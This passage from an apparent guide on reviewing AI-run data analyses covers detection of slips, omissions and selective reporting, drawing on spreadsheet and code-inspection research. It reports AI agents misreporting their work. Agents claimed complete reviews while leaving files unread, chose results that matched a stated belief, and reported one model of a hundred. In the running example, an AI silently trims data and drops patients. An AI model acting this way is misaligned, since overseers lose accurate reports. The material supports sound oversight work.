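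Ferman and Finamor point out that the problem also affects placebo tests, in which researchers look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. A coding error that hides a real effect makes such a test appear to succeed, and few people look for a bug after a reassuring result. The shuffling test for leakage has the same weakness, because the reviewer hopes to see accuracy fall to the level of guessing. If the AI's shuffling code accidentally scrambles the protein measurements before the proteins are chosen and the model is trained, accuracy will fall to that level even when the original script leaks.

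The simplest protection is for reviewers to do the same checks whatever the result, and to decide what they expect before seeing it. Gu and colleagues recommend that analysts write down their expectations, and the returned-products case suggests doing so before reading the AI's explanation. For the protein study, a reviewer could note from the original files that there are 400 patients, that each patient should have one row, and that protein levels can't be negative. Comparing these notes with the table that went into the model then takes a few minutes.

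Filters need a different check, because the reviewer has to see what the AI left out. Listing every value in the brand column would reveal "Nivea Men" next to "Nivea", and listing every value in the order-status column would show which one marks a returned product. The reviewer should also compare the lowest and highest values in each column that matters with the description of the data. That comparison would have been enough to find the 99s.

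## Reading the code for slips in indexing, signs, units and formulas

Suppose the AI in the protein study joins its tables and then saves the protein levels to one file and the outcomes to another, with the 400 patients in the same order in both. The protein file starts with a row of column names, but the outcome file doesn't. A later script reads them back:

```python
X = pd.read_csv("proteins.csv", index_col="patient_id")  # 400 patients
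y = pd.read_csv("outcomes.csv")  # first outcome becomes a column name, 399 left
X = X.iloc[:len(y)]              # drops the last patient so the lengths match
```

By default, pandas reads the first line of a file as column names, so the first patient's outcome is lost and each patient gets the next patient's outcome. Adding `header=None` to the second line of the code would fix this.

Without the third line, the script would have stopped with an error, because the model needs one outcome per patient. An agent that gets such an error tries again, and trimming the longer table is a quick way to stop the error, but it also removes the clearest sign that something is wrong.

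The output looks normal. If 120 of the 400 patients were readmitted, the shifted column still contains 119 or 120 readmissions, so the rate stays at about 30%. If the patients are in random order, about 58% of them still have the right label, because two random patients have the same outcome with a probability of 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. But the labels are now unrelated to the proteins, so the AI reports that the proteins don't predict readmission, which is believable. If the file lists all the readmitted patients first, the same slip changes only one label and barely affects the result.

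A reviewer can find the shift by comparing a few patients' labels with the original records. One patient's label will match despite the shift 58% of the time, but five patients' labels will all match only about 7% of the time (0.58⁵).

### Slips that show in the output

Suppose the laboratory reports one protein in micrograms per litre, but the script multiplies it by 1,000 as if it were in milligrams. A patient's level of 5 becomes 5,000. Anyone who knows the protein and sees its average will notice the error, and so will anyone who compares the highest value with the description of the data.

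This unit error is easy to see but may do no harm to the model. Many scripts first rescale each variable by subtracting its mean *m* and dividing by its standard deviation *s*. If every value is 1,000 times too large, the factor cancels out:

(1000*x* − 1000*m*) / (1000*s*) = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

The model and its accuracy are then unchanged. The error affects only the reported protein levels and any threshold a doctor might take from them. The error is much worse if two laboratories did the tests and only one laboratory's values are too large. The model can then learn which laboratory tested a patient, and if one laboratory serves a hospital with sicker patients, that information will help it predict readmission.

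A sign error can be hard to notice. Suppose the script codes readmitted patients as 0 and the others as 1, but the AI reads 1 as "readmitted". The model trains and tests on the same swapped labels, so its accuracy doesn't change, but every conclusion about which proteins raise the risk of readmission is backwards.

| Slip | Effect on the result | What looks odd |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes shifted by one row | The proteins look useless | 399 patients, not 400 |
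| One protein 1,000 times too high for everyone | Often none on accuracy | The protein's average and range |
| One protein 1,000 times too high at one laboratory | The model may learn which laboratory did the test | Two clumps of values, far apart |
| Outcome coded backwards | Same accuracy, opposite conclusion | Known risks, such as earlier admissions, seem to protect patients |

Proofreading shows a similar pattern. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, reports that people find close to 90% of spelling mistakes when the result isn't a word, but only about 70% when it is a different real word. A level of 5,000 is like a misspelling that isn't a word, and a neighbour's outcome is like one that produces a different real word.

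But people often miss errors even when they are visible in the output. Spreadsheet users commonly ask a colleague to check whether the numbers seem reasonable. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, calls this a good way to begin, but knows of no evidence that it substantially reduces errors or catches the most serious ones. A reviewer who wants to find unit errors should therefore compare each column with a range written down in advance, rather than just look through the results.

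### Errors planted in spreadsheets

A spreadsheet with formulas is a small data analysis, so experiments with errors planted in spreadsheets come closest to testing how well people check an AI's code. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 undergraduates a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took steps to prevent rushing. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors and were overconfident about how well they had done.

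Other experiments gave similar results. Aurigemma and Panko (2014), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection*, cite eight experiments in which a total of 982 participants also found 63% of the planted errors. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, gives an average of 60% across nine experiments. Participants missed more than a third of the errors even though they knew to look for them and some of the spreadsheets were very small.

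Reviewers of an AI's code have the advantage that they didn't write it. In Panko (1996), *Hitting the Wall*, 72 students built a spreadsheet to price a garden wall, a task that takes about 25 cells. Of the 19 who had made an error and then checked their own work, only three corrected it. Panko suspects that the mindset that leads someone to make an error also keeps them from seeing it later. If so, a researcher who told the AI which formula to use is partly checking their own work when they review its code, so someone else should check the formula.

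### Which planted errors people find

Panko sorts spreadsheet errors into omissions, mechanical errors (such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell) and logic errors. Logic errors are formulas that use the wrong method or express the right one incorrectly, so they include conceptual errors and some slips, such as a misplaced bracket.

In the 1999 experiment, Panko reports, detection approached 90% only for typing and pointing errors in short formulas. It was far lower for logic errors, for omissions, and for mechanical errors in long formulas. The length of a formula therefore seems to matter as well as the type of error. The two lines below calculate the difference between two readmission rates and its standard error:

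```python
diff = p1 - p2
se = sqrt(p1*(1 - p1)/n1 + p2*(1 - p1)/n2)  # the last p1 should be p2
```

If someone had swapped `p1` and `p2` in the first line, a reader could see it at a glance, and the result would have the wrong sign. The slip in the second line is just as simple, but to find it a reader has to compare the formula with the correct one symbol by symbol. It is also hard to notice in the result. With the rates of 35% and 27% from the repeat-admissions example and 400 rows in each group, the standard error comes out at 3.2 percentage points instead of 3.3. With other rates, the same slip could make a much bigger difference. A reviewer can ask the AI to calculate the two halves of the formula on separate lines, which makes each line shorter.

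Panko's comparison is the most useful one available for mechanical errors, but it includes only eight errors, about two each of short slips, long slips, logic errors and omissions. One unusually obscure error could therefore account for much of a difference between types.

Other experiments, reviewed in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008), mostly had similar results. In one, by Teo and Tan, people built a spreadsheet and later changed some of its inputs. While doing so, they corrected 39% of their own mechanical errors and 30% of their logic errors and omissions. Nobody had asked them to inspect the spreadsheet, so these rates are not comparable with Panko's, but mechanical errors were again somewhat easier to find. They also made many new errors, so a laboratory should have someone check the corrections too.

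An older study by Allwood looked at people solving statistics problems, a task closer to data analysis. According to Panko, they detected only about half of their own logical errors and a much smaller share of their omissions.

Detection rates also vary widely from one error to another, which an average doesn't show. Panko describes a 2004 experiment by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest errors. Half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, and three had rates below 10%. No participant found all 14. A laboratory that knows only its average detection rate could therefore be unaware of several kinds of slip that almost nobody on its staff would find.

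Powell and colleagues report that participants in Howe and Simkin's experiment found 67% of the planted errors, but that the researchers found no significant factors explaining the detection rate for each type of error. Some types may still be easier to find than others, but a laboratory can't use this experiment to predict who will find which type.

Teo and Lee-Partridge (2001), in *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection*, found that detection depended on the type of error, how prominent it was, and practice. According to Powell and colleagues, practice helped more with logic errors and omissions than with mechanical errors. This may be because people can learn which logic errors to expect, whereas a mechanical slip can be anywhere, so they have to read every line.

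### Whether experts find more slips

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) compared how knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the software affect error-finding. They asked 30 certified accountants and 30 business students to look for errors in six small spreadsheets with up to two errors each. Some were accounting errors, such as a misunderstanding of depreciation, and others were errors in using the spreadsheet, such as a formula that refers to the wrong cell.

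Although the researchers describe the errors as simple and conspicuous, the participants found about 55% of them. The accountants were better than the others at finding accounting errors. Spreadsheet experts worked faster than novices but were no better at finding formula errors. Both results compare different people on the same type of error, so they don't show whether accounting errors or formula errors are easier to find.

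For the protein study, this suggests that a professional programmer may read the script faster than the hospital researcher without finding more of the slips. But the evidence is mixed. In surveys by Purser and Chadwick, also covered by Powell and colleagues, experienced spreadsheet users found a much higher share of the errors than novices did. Someone who can't read Python won't find the missing `header=None`. Among reviewers with a working knowledge of the language, though, a laboratory probably gains more from a careful reader with enough time than from its most senior programmer.

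### One reader or three

The students in Panko's 1999 experiment inspected the spreadsheet alone, then again in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors, and the groups found 83%.

If three people each had a 37% chance of missing any given error, and missed errors independently, together they would find 1 − 0.37³, or 95%, of the errors. The groups found fewer because, as with pairs of reviewers, some errors are hard for everyone. If each reader has a 90% chance of finding an easy error and a 36% chance of finding a hard one, and half the errors are hard, three readers find 87%, which is close to the real figure. Most of the improvement over a single reader comes from the hard errors, where detection rises from 36% to 74%. Panko also found that working in groups helped most with the types of error that individuals found hardest.

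Groups also find more errors than individuals when they read programs. Panko cites an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individuals found 23% of the planted errors and teams of three found 44%, with the best team finding 63%.

In Panko's experiment, no group found an error in its meeting that a member hadn't already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) cites several studies in which review meetings didn't help people find defects, and one in which they did. A laboratory can therefore have people read the script separately and merge their lists, which takes less time than a meeting. The paper also cites a study that found two to be the best number of reviewers.

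A small rise in the detection rate can matter a great deal when a result depends on many steps. Panko uses the formula

*P* = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

for the chance that a final figure is wrong, where *e* is the chance of an error in each step and *N* is the number of steps that lead to the figure. With 50 steps and a 1% chance of an error in each, *P* is 39%. If one reader finds and fixes 63% of the errors, *e* falls to 0.37% and *P* to 17%. If three readers find 83%, *P* falls to 8%.

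The calculation assumes that errors are independent, any error makes the final figure wrong, and every correction is right. The 1% is at the low end of Panko's range for people of 1% to 5% per cell or line of code. The rate for current AI systems may be well below that, but an AI can also write a much longer script.

### Reading a program or running it

Researchers have also planted errors in programs and compared people who read the code with people who ran it on test inputs. *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes four such experiments, by Hetzel, by Myers, by Basili and Selby, and by Kamsties and Lott.

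| Experiment | Participants | Average share found | Readers compared with testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzel, 1976 | 39 students and professionals | About 50% of the failures that the tests revealed | Readers did worse |
| Myers, 1978 | 59 developers at IBM | About 33% of the errors | No clear difference |
| Basili and Selby, 1987 | 32 professionals | About 50% of the possible failures | Readers did better |
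| Kamsties and Lott, 1995 (second run) | 23 students | About 50% of the errors | No clear difference |

The programs were short, with at most 365 lines, and most participants had hours to work on them. The average shares combine readers and testers, so they aren't detection rates for reading alone. The share in the first row is especially discouraging because people overlooked about half of the failures even though the tests had produced visibly wrong output. Myers's participants also overlooked many failures that appeared in their output.

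Basili and Selby's 1987 paper also compared the methods by type of error. Code readers found more interface faults than testers did, and people who tested the program against its specification found more control faults. An interface fault is a mismatch between parts of a program, such as one part passing values to another in the wrong order. A control fault makes the program take the wrong branch. Kamsties and Lott also found that some types of fault were easier to locate with one method than with another.

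These comparisons help a laboratory choose a method for a given type of fault, but they don't show which type is easiest to find. Readers could do better than testers on interface faults and still find fewer of those than of any other type. The missing `header=None` resembles an interface fault, since one script writes a file without column names and another expects them. This is a reason to take particular care when reading the lines where a script loads or saves data.

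The readers in the last two experiments used a method that suits AI-written code well. Working at first without the specification, they described in their own words what each small block of code did, combined these notes into a description of the whole program, and then compared it with the official specification. A reader using this method on the protein study's script would write "keeps as many patients as there are outcomes" next to the third line, and would probably wonder why the numbers differed. A reader who had already seen the AI's comment "align features and labels" might not notice the problem.

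In Kamsties and Lott's experiment, people who read the code took a long time to find inconsistencies but then needed very little time to locate the fault. People who ran tests found failures faster and were the most efficient overall, even though they then had to search for the cause.

A data analysis is hard to test because the tester needs to know the right answer. Panko considers this the most serious problem with testing spreadsheets, since the spreadsheet usually contains the only calculation of the result. A reviewer checking an AI's script can get around the problem by planting an answer in the data. In the protein study, the reviewer adds an invented protein to the original records, with a level of 1 for every patient who was readmitted and 0 for everyone else, and reruns the whole analysis. A sound script should select that protein and predict nearly every outcome correctly. If the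 labels have shifted by one row, accuracy will be no better than guessing.

This test complements the shuffling test for leakage, in which accuracy should fall. It can also expose an outcome coded backwards, if the reviewer checks that the AI reports the invented protein as raising the risk. It won't find a unit error in the measurements of a real protein.

Software that scans for suspicious formulas is a poor substitute for reading. Aurigemma and Panko tested two widely used programs on errors that people had made naturally while building a spreadsheet. The programs did very poorly on every category of error, while human inspectors did about as well as in earlier research. A wrong formula often contains nothing unusual for a program to flag. For example, the second line of the label-shifting script is ordinary Python, and it is wrong only because of what is in the file.

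### What reviewers write comments about

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied ordinary code review using 388 defects found in nine reviews at a software company and 371 found in 23 reviews by students. About 75% of the defects had no effect on what the program did but made the code harder to understand or change, for example through an unclear name, a missing comment or a duplicated passage. This figure is a share of the defects reviewers found, so it doesn't measure how many they missed.

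This does not show that reviewers miss most errors that affect results. Suppose a reviewer of the protein script makes 40 valid comments, of which 30 (75%) are about names and layout and 10 are about slips that change a number. That reviewer found every such slip if the script had 10, but only a quarter of them if it had 40.

The developers had also tested their code before the review, which removed some of the errors that affect results but left most of the untidiness. An AI that runs its own code and fixes the errors that stop it from running does the same, so reviews of AI-run analyses may well produce a similar mix of comments.

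Beller and colleagues found the same ratio of about 75 to 25 in more than 1,400 changes that developers made during reviews of two open-source projects. One was GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules, so the pattern also appears in scientific software. They counted changes to the code rather than reviewers' comments because developers ignored 7% to 35% of the comments.

These studies do show how reviewers divide their comments. Comments on readability are valuable for software that people will maintain for years, but Mäntylä and Lassenius point out that looking for such problems makes little sense if nobody will develop the program further. Many analysis scripts run only a few times, so a laboratory could ask reviewers of such scripts to report only what could change a number or a conclusion, and to mention names and layout only where these kept them from following the code.

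A general list of error types may not focus reviewers in this way. When Purser and Chadwick explained the types of error to their survey participants, the participants reported more weaknesses in the spreadsheet's design but fewer errors that made a number wrong.

### When nobody shows the reviewer the code

The best-known case of row shifts and reversed labels in science comes from cancer research. In 2006, researchers at Duke University reported in *Nature Medicine* that gene activity in laboratory-grown cancer cells could predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, biostatisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, tried to reproduce this result and several related ones, and described what they found in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009).

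Some of the published gene lists were off by one row. The analysis software needed a list of gene labels without a header, and a header would move every label down by one. The software would then pick out a gene by its position and report its neighbour's name. The protein script has almost the same mistake, because its second line is written as if there were a header when there isn't one. For some drugs, the labels for sensitive and resistant cells were also reversed, so the method could have steered patients towards the drugs least likely to help them.

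Duke was already using such predictions to assign patients to treatments in clinical trials. It ended the trials in 2010, and journals retracted several of the papers. In 2015, the US Office of Research Integrity found that one of the researchers, Anil Potti, had committed misconduct by including false data, so the problems were not all honest mistakes.

The papers had passed peer review, but that is weak evidence about how well people find off-by-one errors when they read code. Peer reviewers normally see an article and its tables, not the code, and a gene list shifted by one row still contains only real genes. Baggerly and Coombes found the shift by rerunning the analysis from the data and noticing that their list matched the published one if they moved it by a row. They also remark that the most common errors in such work are simple, and that someone with the right files has a reasonable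 chance of finding them.

In the spreadsheet experiments, by contrast, people had the formulas in front of them and still missed many errors. In a second experiment by Galletta and others, 113 business students looked for errors on paper or on a screen, with either the formulas or only the resulting numbers. They found about half of the errors. Students who could see the formulas found no more than those who couldn't, while those who worked on paper found more than those who used a screen but took longer. Perhaps most of the errors were visible in the numbers, or perhaps the students who had the formulas didn't study them closely. A laboratory can't assume that its reviewers will find slips just because they can see the code.

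The share of errors that a review catches is roughly

(share of errors in material the reviewer sees) × (detection rate for that material).

If half of the AI's slips are in the script that prepared the files and half are in the script that fits the model, a reviewer who is given only the second script and finds 60% of the slips in it will catch only 30% of the total. Adding a second reader of the same script might raise the share found there to 75%, and the share of the total to 37.5%. Giving the first reader both scripts, with enough time to read them, would raise the share of the total to 60%.

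A laboratory that plants errors to test its reviewers should record which files each reviewer opened, because overlooking an error in a file and never opening the file need different remedies. If a reviewer missed the shifted labels and never opened the script that loads the outcomes, more practice at reading Python won't help.

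## Noticing what is missing

Suppose 30 of the 400 patients in the protein study came from a ward for frail patients, where staff left part of the discharge form blank. Before fitting its model, the AI tidies the table with one line:

```python
data = data.dropna()  # removes every patient with a blank in any column
```

The table shrinks from 400 patients to 370, and the AI's summary doesn't mention it. Frail patients tend to have low levels of one of the proteins, and 26 of these 30 came back to hospital, so leaving them out changes the result for that protein:

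| | All 400 patients | Without the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| High protein, readmitted | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Low protein, readmitted | 60 of 200 (30%) | 34 of 170 (20%) |
| Difference | 0 points | 10 points |
| 95% interval | −9.0 to 9.0 | 1.3 to 18.7 |

The AI reports that patients with high levels come back more often. Every number in the summary is right for the patients it covers, so a reviewer who checks it sentence by sentence finds no error. If the summary gives the sample size of 370, a reviewer can notice that patients are missing, but only if they remember that the hospital sent data on 400.

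Leaving patients out of an analysis isn't always wrong. But if the AI had written that it dropped 30 patients with incomplete forms, and that 26 of them came back, most clinicians would have objected at once.

### Presence and absence

People learn from what is present more easily than from what is absent, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Rassin, in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*, describes the experiment that established it in humans. In 1980, Newman and colleagues showed participants cards with four symbols each. Participants guessed whether each card was "good" and then learned whether they were right. Those whose good cards had a triangle needed 17.8 cards on average to work out the rule, while those whose good cards had no triangle needed 62.9.

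One possible reason is that people only have to recognise a symbol that is in front of them, but have to recall one that isn't. Another is that there is no limit to the number of things that could be absent. Rassin notes that nobody has tested these explanations.

The effect can be modest. When Rassin gave 82 students puzzles with ten examples on one page and no time limit, they solved an average of 2.9 out of five puzzles about a symbol's presence and 2.5 out of five about its absence. A fifth of the students did better on the absence puzzles. But these students could compare examples that had the symbol with examples that lacked it, whereas a reviewer usually has only one report.

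An experiment with charts is closer to a reviewer's work. In *Making Absence Visible*, Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people bar charts about a made-up place, with some categories missing, such as hydropower. Half of the participants saw the place next to the world average, and half saw it next to two or three real countries or regions. When asked how the place compared, people mentioned something missing in 31% of answers if they saw the world average and 50% if they saw real places. The researchers then showed them the same charts again and asked what they would expect to see that was missing or very small. The rates rose to 88% and 91%.

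Part of that rise comes from the wording, because most natural answers to the second question name something missing. A language model scored whether each answer expressed an absence, not whether it named the right category. The rates without a prompt are more informative, because at least half of the answers didn't mention the gap even though the comparison that revealed it was on the same chart.

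Rassin (2014), in *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, also found that the effect shrinks when people are told that the answer may lie in something absent. A laboratory can try both ideas with little effort by asking every reviewer in writing what they would expect in the report but don't find, and by giving them two or three good reports of similar studies for comparison.

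### Steps, facts and alternatives

Where a reviewer should look depends on what is missing.

| What is missing | Example from the protein study | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A step the AI should have taken | It never checked whether the patients it dropped differed from the rest | Nowhere, so the reviewer has to know that the step belongs there |
| A fact the AI should have reported | It dropped 30 patients | In the code, and in the row counts before and after |
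| Analyses the AI ran and left out | It tried 20 definitions of readmission and reported one | In the log, if the log covers every run |

Missing steps are probably the hardest errors to find, because no file contains them. The business users who reviewed marketing analyses also flagged missing elements less often than explicit flaws. But a reviewer can check whether an AI did a step it claims to have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that left files unread were also more likely to miss planted defects than agents that opened every file. Comparing the required files with those the log shows the agent opened would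 have revealed the gap.

Unreported facts are common because reports are short. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims, so on average a report mentioned 9% of what the agent had done. A report that covered everything would be as long as the log and no easier to review. Only 5% of the claims were about something the agent had not done, so readers seldom see a sentence such as "I did not check the blank forms". Reports were slightly less complete in sessions that needed human correction, but the difference of about 1.6 percentage points was too small to serve as a warning.

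Medical trials offer the best evidence on whether people notice unreported facts. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) checked 119 trial papers against eight topics from CONSORT, a guideline that lists what a trial report should contain. Pairs of experts decided which topics each paper had covered incompletely. The journals' own reviewers, about 2.5 per paper, had questioned 20% of these topics. Junior researchers, one per paper, flagged 86% of them. They had never reviewed a trial paper, but they had taken a short online course and used a detailed checklist.

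Of the eight topics, participant flow is the closest to the missing patients. It covers how many people a trial enrolled, lost and excluded. The journals' reviewers questioned it in 18% of the papers that covered it incompletely and 21% of the papers that covered it properly. The novices flagged it far more often, in 92% of the incomplete papers and 79% of the complete ones. Of the 99 papers the novices flagged, 36% were incomplete, compared with 33% of all 119 papers. An editor could therefore learn almost nothing from either group's flags about which papers were incomplete.

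The false alarms probably arose because the checklist flagged a topic if a single detail was missing, while the experts counted only gaps that would seriously hinder someone who wanted to use the results. The checklist worked far better for checking whether a paper gave the trial's registration. Novices caught 89% of those gaps and raised false alarms in only 5% of the other papers. For an AI-run analysis, it therefore seems better to ask for specific details than to ask whether the report describes exclusions adequately. These details could include how many patients the hospital sent, how many were in the final model, and which line of code removed the others.

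The novices had special training and only one task, so the checklist can't take all the credit for the difference.

Chauvin and colleagues also looked at switched outcomes, where researchers register one main outcome before a trial and report a different one. A reviewer can only find a switch by comparing the paper with the public register. The journals' reviewers caught 4 of 36 switches. The novices, whose checklist told them to make the comparison, caught 22 but also raised false alarms in 23% of the papers without a switch.

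### One analysis chosen from a hundred

A clinical trial's registration at least shows what the researchers planned. Most data analyses aren't registered, and an AI can try many versions in minutes. Suppose the AI in the protein study tests 20 definitions of readmission, such as a return within 7 days or within 30, and reports only one test. If the proteins were unrelated to readmission under every definition and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The definitions overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above the 5% a reader would assume.

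In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou tested whether an AI's choice among such versions can follow a belief. They gave agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 four questions on which human researchers disagree:

- Does immigration make people more or less willing to support the welfare state?
- Is coffee good or bad for people's health?
- Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?
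- Does the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influence body mass index?

For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and 20 received the opposing belief, for a total of 160 agents. Their instructions were to analyse the data rigorously and did not specify a result to reach. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, looking at its earlier results before every new round, and then chose one of its 100 models to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

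Agents with a favourable view of immigration tended to report that it raises support for welfare, and agents with an unfavourable view that it lowers support. The average gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship. Agents with opposing beliefs about coffee also reported different results. On social media and gut bacteria, where people dispute whether an effect exists, believers reported larger effects than sceptics.

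The logs show that agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. For example, two agents found almost the same negative link between immigration and support for welfare. One treated it as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. Either response is reasonable on its own.

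An AI reviewer built on GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the comparisons between beliefs use only those. People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field then judged 40 of the 160, three to a report. They didn't know what the agent believed or that an AI had done the work. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%), and analyses from both sides of each question passed.

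The reviewers had not failed at their task, which was to say whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis. Their instructions stated that "Choosing differently is not a problem". They saw a structured summary of the data, variables, model and method of inference. The two summaries printed in the paper don't include the result or the other 99 models. A reviewer could correctly pass both an analysis that found a positive effect and one that found a negative effect.

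The high pass rate is weaker evidence that the analyses were sound than it appears. Individual reviewers passed 69% of the analyses they saw, and their chance-corrected agreement (Gwet's AC1) was only 0.30. If every reviewer had passed a random 69%, a majority would have passed about 77% of the analyses (3 × 0.69² × 0.31 + 0.69³), almost exactly the real figure. So the votes are little help in identifying which of the 40 analyses were better. Some that passed may have had serious errors that only one of the three reviewers recognised.

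The reviewers would have needed all 100 results, and the order the agent got them in, to see the selection. They would also have needed to know what other reasonable analyses find. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 models that had passed the AI review, including some from agents with no stated belief, and 71% of them gave a negative effect. The choice of immigration measure mattered especially. Models that used the share of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative effects, while those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones, and agents who favoured immigration were more likely to use the flow. Reviewers could not call that measure an error, but with the log they could see whether an agent had turned to it after getting unwelcome results.

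The paper proposes a number for how unusual a reported result is, called the m-value. For a reported result *t*,

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ *t*) and (share with a result ≥ *t*).

If 2 of 100 reasonable versions of the protein study give a difference at least as large as the one reported, *m* is 0.04. When the researchers calculated *m* for 897 analyses by 42 human teams, 13.5% had an *m* below 0.05. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same collection of reasonable versions, about 5% would have.

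A small *m* is a reason to ask how someone chose the analysis, but doesn't show that the analysis is wrong. If nearly every version of the protein study drops the 30 frail patients, the one version that keeps them will look extreme even though it is the correct one. The collection of analyses also depends on what the agents try and on an AI reviewer that agreed with the human majority on only 28 of 40 analyses.

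### What logs and code add

The experiment by Luo and colleagues, already mentioned for leakage, measured how much more an auditor detects with the logs and code than with the finished paper alone. The only auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no people took part. For each of four flaws, the model judged 200 AI-run research projects, half of which had the flaw. Its instructions described what to look for.

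| Flaw | Detected, paper alone | Detected, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of accuracy measures | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

Of the four errors, reporting only the best results was detected least often from the paper alone, which makes sense because the evidence is in the experiments the paper leaves out. With the logs and code, the detection rate doubled and false alarms barely changed.

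Even so, the auditor missed a third of these cases. Its false alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where probably fewer than half of projects have the flaw. If 10 projects in 100 had it, the auditor would flag about 7 of them and about 24 of the 90 without it.

The auditor received the logs and code together, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. Luo and colleagues think logs help most with selective reporting and code with leakage. They also planted some of the flaws by hand, including the leakage, and altered the logs to match, so those logs recorded the flaws more reliably than an AI's own logs might.

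Human reviewers would gain the same information from the records, but we don't know how much more they would detect. A person can't read every line of a long log, and even AI auditors that have the records can miss an omission. In one example from *DiscoveryAgent*, all three auditors missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it.

A reviewer should therefore search the log for specific things. For the protein study, the reviewer could find every command that removes rows or fits a model, then compare the counts with the report. If the log contains 20 fitted models and the report describes one, the reviewer can ask for the other 19 results. This works only if the log includes abandoned attempts, so a laboratory should have its software record every run automatically instead of relying on the AI to list them afterwards.

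## Whether clean code and confident explanations hide errors

A complete log helps only if the reviewer opens it, and someone who has just read a tidy script and a confident summary may see no reason to. In the protein study, the slip that gave each patient the next patient's outcome could look like either of these:

```python
# Messy version
d2=pd.read_csv("outcomes.csv")
X=X.iloc[:len(d2)]   #fix??

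# Clean version
# Load the outcomes and align the protein measurements with them
outcomes = pd.read_csv("outcomes.csv")
proteins = proteins.iloc[:len(outcomes)]
```

Both versions treat the first patient's outcome as a column name, trim the protein table to match, and give the same wrong answer. The note "fix??" might make a reviewer suspicious of the messy version, but names like `d2` make it harder to work out what the code does. The clean version is easy to follow, but a reviewer who believes its comment will think the rows are aligned.

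### Two opposite predictions

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that errors in AI code are unusually hard to see. People make programming errors for many reasons, such as a lapse of memory or a misapplied rule, and a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot the error. A language model produces likely sequences of text, so its code looks plausible even when it is wrong. Reviewers can also approve code without realising that they don't understand it. Spinellis cites a finding that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday devices such as sewing machines, and suspects that the same applies to code. The essay doesn't report an experiment on code review.

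Working programmers often make a similar argument about tidy code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help analyse a sample of 3,100 articles and forum threads. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another wrote that reviewers approve code faster if it looks professional. From such remarks, Agarwal and colleagues hypothesise that plausible-looking code makes people review less deeply and so find fewer errors. They also propose that scepticism towards AI code can make up for this, but they tested neither idea.

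The argument is strongest if reviewers use untidiness to decide which scripts to check. Suppose people have written 100 scripts, 50 messy and 50 tidy. Careless work produces both mess and errors, so 30 of the messy scripts have a serious error but only 10 of the tidy ones do. A reviewer with time to check 50 scripts picks the messy ones, which include 30 of the 40 faulty scripts. Now suppose an AI writes 100 scripts, of which 40 are faulty and all are tidy. The reviewer has to pick 50 at random, and about 20 of those will be faulty. The reviewer therefore checks a third fewer faulty scripts, even if the errors in each script are as easy to see as before.

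The opposing argument is that readable code lets reviewers concentrate on the logic. A reviewer of the messy version has to work out what `X` and `d2` contain before checking whether their rows match, and may run out of time or patience first.

Both arguments could be right. Clean code could lead reviewers to open fewer scripts but find more of the errors in those they do read. "Clean" also covers several things that a laboratory can change separately: layout, names, comments, the written explanation, and whether reviewers know that an AI did the work.

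### Layout and names

Albayrak and Davenport (2010), in *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections*, directly tested the effects of layout and names on code inspection. They gave 88 first-year students about 100 lines of Java with six planted errors. Each student got one of four versions: tidy code, code with ten bad names, code with ten indentation and spacing faults, or code with six bad names and four layout faults.

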